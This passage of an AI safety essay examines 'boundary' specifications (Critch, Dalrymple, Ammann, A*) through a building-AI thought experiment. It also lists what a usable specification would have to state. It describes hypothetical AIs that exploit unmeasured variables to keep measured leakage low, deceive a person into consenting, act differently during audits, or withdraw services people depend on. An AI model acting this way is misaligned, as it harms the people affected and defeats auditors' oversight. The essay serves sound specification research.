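Ammann's comparison with doing nothing suggests a stronger reply. The auditor can switch off the whole AI instead of testing the gases one at a time. If the resident then goes out every evening instead of half of them, the AI must have been affecting her. The auditor can learn this without knowing that there are two gases. However, the test works only if the AI behaves the same way during it as at other times. The test also measures the AI's total influence, so it would give the same result for an AI that persuaded the resident to stay in by telling her about a storm. The auditor still has to choose which effects on the resident to measure, and an auditor who records only outings will miss a gas that damages memory.

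It can also be unclear what counts as doing "nothing". A commenter on Lakin's compilation imagined an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and then stops maintaining it. People die because the AI does nothing, although it has not crossed anybody's boundary. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be like theft. That may be right, but whoever applies the rule would then have to track promises as well as leaks across boundaries.

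Ammann also plans for software that checks, while a system is running, whether new observations fit the mathematical model of its environment. A poor fit would suggest that the model omits a variable, which is how Jaynes advised physicists to interpret surprises. The check would detect an omitted variable only if that variable disturbs something the software measures.

These replies therefore don't refute the argument. The problem is tolerable for auditors looking for agents, because finding some hidden agents is useful even if they can't show they have found them all. It is more serious for a rule that lets an AI act whenever measured leakage is zero.

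### Where does the resident end?

A doctor might put the resident's boundary at her skin, while a lawyer might put it at her front door. If the AI changes her locks while she is out, it crosses the lawyer's boundary but not the doctor's. Two AI systems that used different variables could disagree about whether one of them had broken the rule, even if each had followed it by its own calculations. More data may not resolve the disagreement, because observers can agree on every prediction and still disagree about which variable belongs to the environment, as in the example of the two bits that swap values.

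A commenter on Lakin's dialogue with Dalrymple made a milder version of this argument. Some boundaries, such as the one around a human body, may be intuitive, but property rights and a town's authority depend on local law and custom. Even for bodies, the commenter could not find a single rule for when a fetus gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia is always a violation, or how much alcohol one person can give another. The carbon dioxide people exhale also crosses other people's boundaries.

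Critch is more optimistic. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he argues that a preference for preserving boundaries could play a special role in bargaining, because boundaries have a relatively objective meaning that different parties can check. He expects very different agents to understand concepts such as mutual information and causation. He also suggests that groups of living things tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries, but labels this speculation. However, the doctor and the lawyer could both use Critch's definition of infiltration and still disagree about the locks, because they would put different things into V and E.

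A third party can settle which boundary to use by choosing one for everyone. Speed limits work even though speed is relative, because the law measures speed against the road. A legislature or regulator could similarly fix the variables, the time step and the reference distribution. The commenter suggested following the boundaries that the law already protects, which would also make such AI systems easier to introduce. Letting a third party choose answers the objection that a rule needs one boundary, but it doesn't show that the chosen boundary is a good one. Ammann treats choosing a good boundary as a research problem. She wants methods that let the people affected by a specification deliberate about acceptable risks, and ways of combining their preferences when they disagree.

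An AI must also be able to apply the chosen boundary. The law may refer to "skin" and "home" while the AI predicts the world with variables that match neither. Dalrymple wanted a safety property that developers could check even if the AI described the world in unfamiliar ways that changed as it learned ("alien and shifting predictive ontologies"). He mainly expected people to help build the AI's model, which would make some of its variables familiar. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents guarantees a translation in some other cases, but only if people and the AI make the same predictions and the variable meets strict conditions.

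Choosing one boundary for everyone also makes omitted variables a more pressing problem. If the official list includes the sedative but not its counterpart, an AI under pressure to keep measured leakage low can exploit the same omission in every building.

### Would a predictable person count for less?

Krakauer and colleagues proposed organismal individuality, A*, as a tool for biology, not a guide to ethics. Someone who wanted an impartial standard for protection might still use it, because it applies equally to humans, animals and machines. The following argument against that use is an inference from their formula.

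Suppose we describe each resident of the building only by whether she stays in or goes out each evening. One resident goes out on half of all evenings, and nine times in ten she does the same as the evening before, so her A* is 0.53 bits. Her neighbour stays in 99 evenings out of 100. Since A* can't exceed the entropy of her present state, it is at most 0.08 bits, however well one evening predicts the next. A third resident, who is ill and never leaves her bed, has an A* of zero. If protection were proportional to A*, this third resident would get none, even though she depends most on other people.

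Predictability raises A* when someone's present state helps predict her next one, but lowers it when she can be predicted without looking at her at all. Someone who tossed a coin each evening to decide whether to go out would also have an A* of zero, because her behaviour on one evening would not help predict her behaviour on the next.

The rule would also reward an AI for harming people. By locking the first resident in her apartment, the AI would reduce her A* from 0.53 bits to zero and so reduce the protection it owed her. A richer description that included her thoughts and conversations would keep her score above zero, but confinement could still lower it by making her life more uniform. Since A* never falls when a system grows, the rule would give a resident together with her furniture at least as much protection as the resident alone, and it might give a large memory chip more than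 either.

Setting her state at random, or using the highest score any probabilities could give, would remove the penalty for always staying in. But then a healthy resident and a light switch can each score 1 bit if we describe both by two states. A third party could instead give every resident the same reference distribution, based on the whole building. If the third party also used the same transition probabilities for everyone, all the residents would score equally, but because of the decision to treat them alike and not because of anything A* measured.

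This argument therefore succeeds against A* as a ground for protection. It has less force against Dalrymple's proposal, because he starts with the beings he wants to protect. In the dialogue, he agreed that by "boundaries" he meant mainly those around moral patients, the beings whose interests matter morally. These are mostly humans, but to some degree also animals and plants, and perhaps nations. But he also suggested that building the concept of a boundary into an AI's basic description of the world might make the AI more likely to recognise moral patients as things that exist. Recognising someone does not require deciding how much she matters, so a rough boundary could help with recognition even if it gave no basis for ranking people.

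### Can consent carry the rule instead?

Dalrymple accepted that some boundary crossings are good. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut her open to remove a tumour, and an AI that protected her skin too zealously would prevent the operation. He hoped that Critch's "boundary protocols" would deal with such cases. He considered them strictly better than his own version of boundaries, but did not see how to work out the mathematics.

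Basing the rule on consent avoids some of the problems with entropy. Whether the patient agreed to the operation does not depend on how uncertain anybody was about her answer. An AI that predicted her agreement with certainty would still have to ask. Consent also protects a person of regular habits as much as anyone else, because she can refuse just as effectively. Researchers follow the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, without calculating anybody's mutual information, and Critch points to it as a direct account of how a highly intelligent institution should respect people's autonomy.

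But consent needs its own test. Lies do not count as infiltration, so an AI could stay within a limit on infiltration and still trick someone into agreeing to almost anything. In a later post, which Lakin quotes, Critch uses a broader standard for when people are deciding whether to correct an AI. The AI should not interfere with their perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that reduces their ability to decide for themselves. This covers deception, but someone still has to judge whether an argument has informed a person or weakened her ability to decide.

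Some boundary crossings are justified even without consent, as when surgeons operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency. The commenter who imagined the AI that ran the economy also argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical from most points of view. Lakin wondered whether the theory should minimise the total number of boundary violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences.

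The rule could also be based on causal influence alone, forbidding the AI from changing what someone would otherwise have thought or done. Like a rule based on consent, this wouldn't depend on how certain the AI was, but it would prohibit useful advice. To allow advice, the rule would have to distinguish acceptable routes of influence from unacceptable ones, which brings back Critch's division between perception and interior.

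Neither alternative solves the problem of omitted variables. A resident cannot consent to a gas that nobody has told her about, and an auditor may not notice what it does to her. People would also still have to choose a boundary to decide whose consent the AI needs. Before changing the locks, for example, it might have to ask the tenant, the building's owner or both. But people can use tenancy law to decide whom it must ask, without a general theory of where individuals end.

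### What a usable specification would have to state

No published specification of personal boundaries among the proposals above settles all the choices that these arguments expose. Dalrymple, Critch and Ammann each address some of them, and the rest follow from the examples. A specification that developers could actually use would have to state:

- Whom it protects. People would have to decide this before measuring anything, so that a low score could not remove someone's protection.
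- Which variables describe each person's interior, senses and actions, which describe the surroundings, and how an AI with different variables should translate them.
- How long a time step lasts, how far ahead to look for effects, and how to combine the steps. If 1 bit leaks in one step out of a million, the average leakage is a millionth of a bit per step but the maximum is 1 bit.
- Which interventions to compare and how much weight each one gets. If the calculation also needs observed probabilities, the specification must say who supplies them, and it should not be the AI whose conduct is in question.
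- What the AI would be doing if it did "nothing", including which services it must continue because people have come to depend on them.
- How much leakage is acceptable, both from one AI and from many acting at once, since even breathing causes some.
- Which crossings a person can permit, what makes her consent valid, and what to do when she is unable to give it.
- What happens when observations stop fitting the model, for example whether the AI has to stop until somebody has looked for a missing variable.
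- Which harms the rule does not cover, such as cancer or polluted water, and which other rules deal with them.

People would still have to make these choices even with better proof tools. Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving that a design meets its specification, trust will depend increasingly on the specification and the assumptions around it, so people will need to check those most carefully. A computer could correctly prove that the building's AI never exceeds the permitted level of the first gas even if the model left out the second gas.
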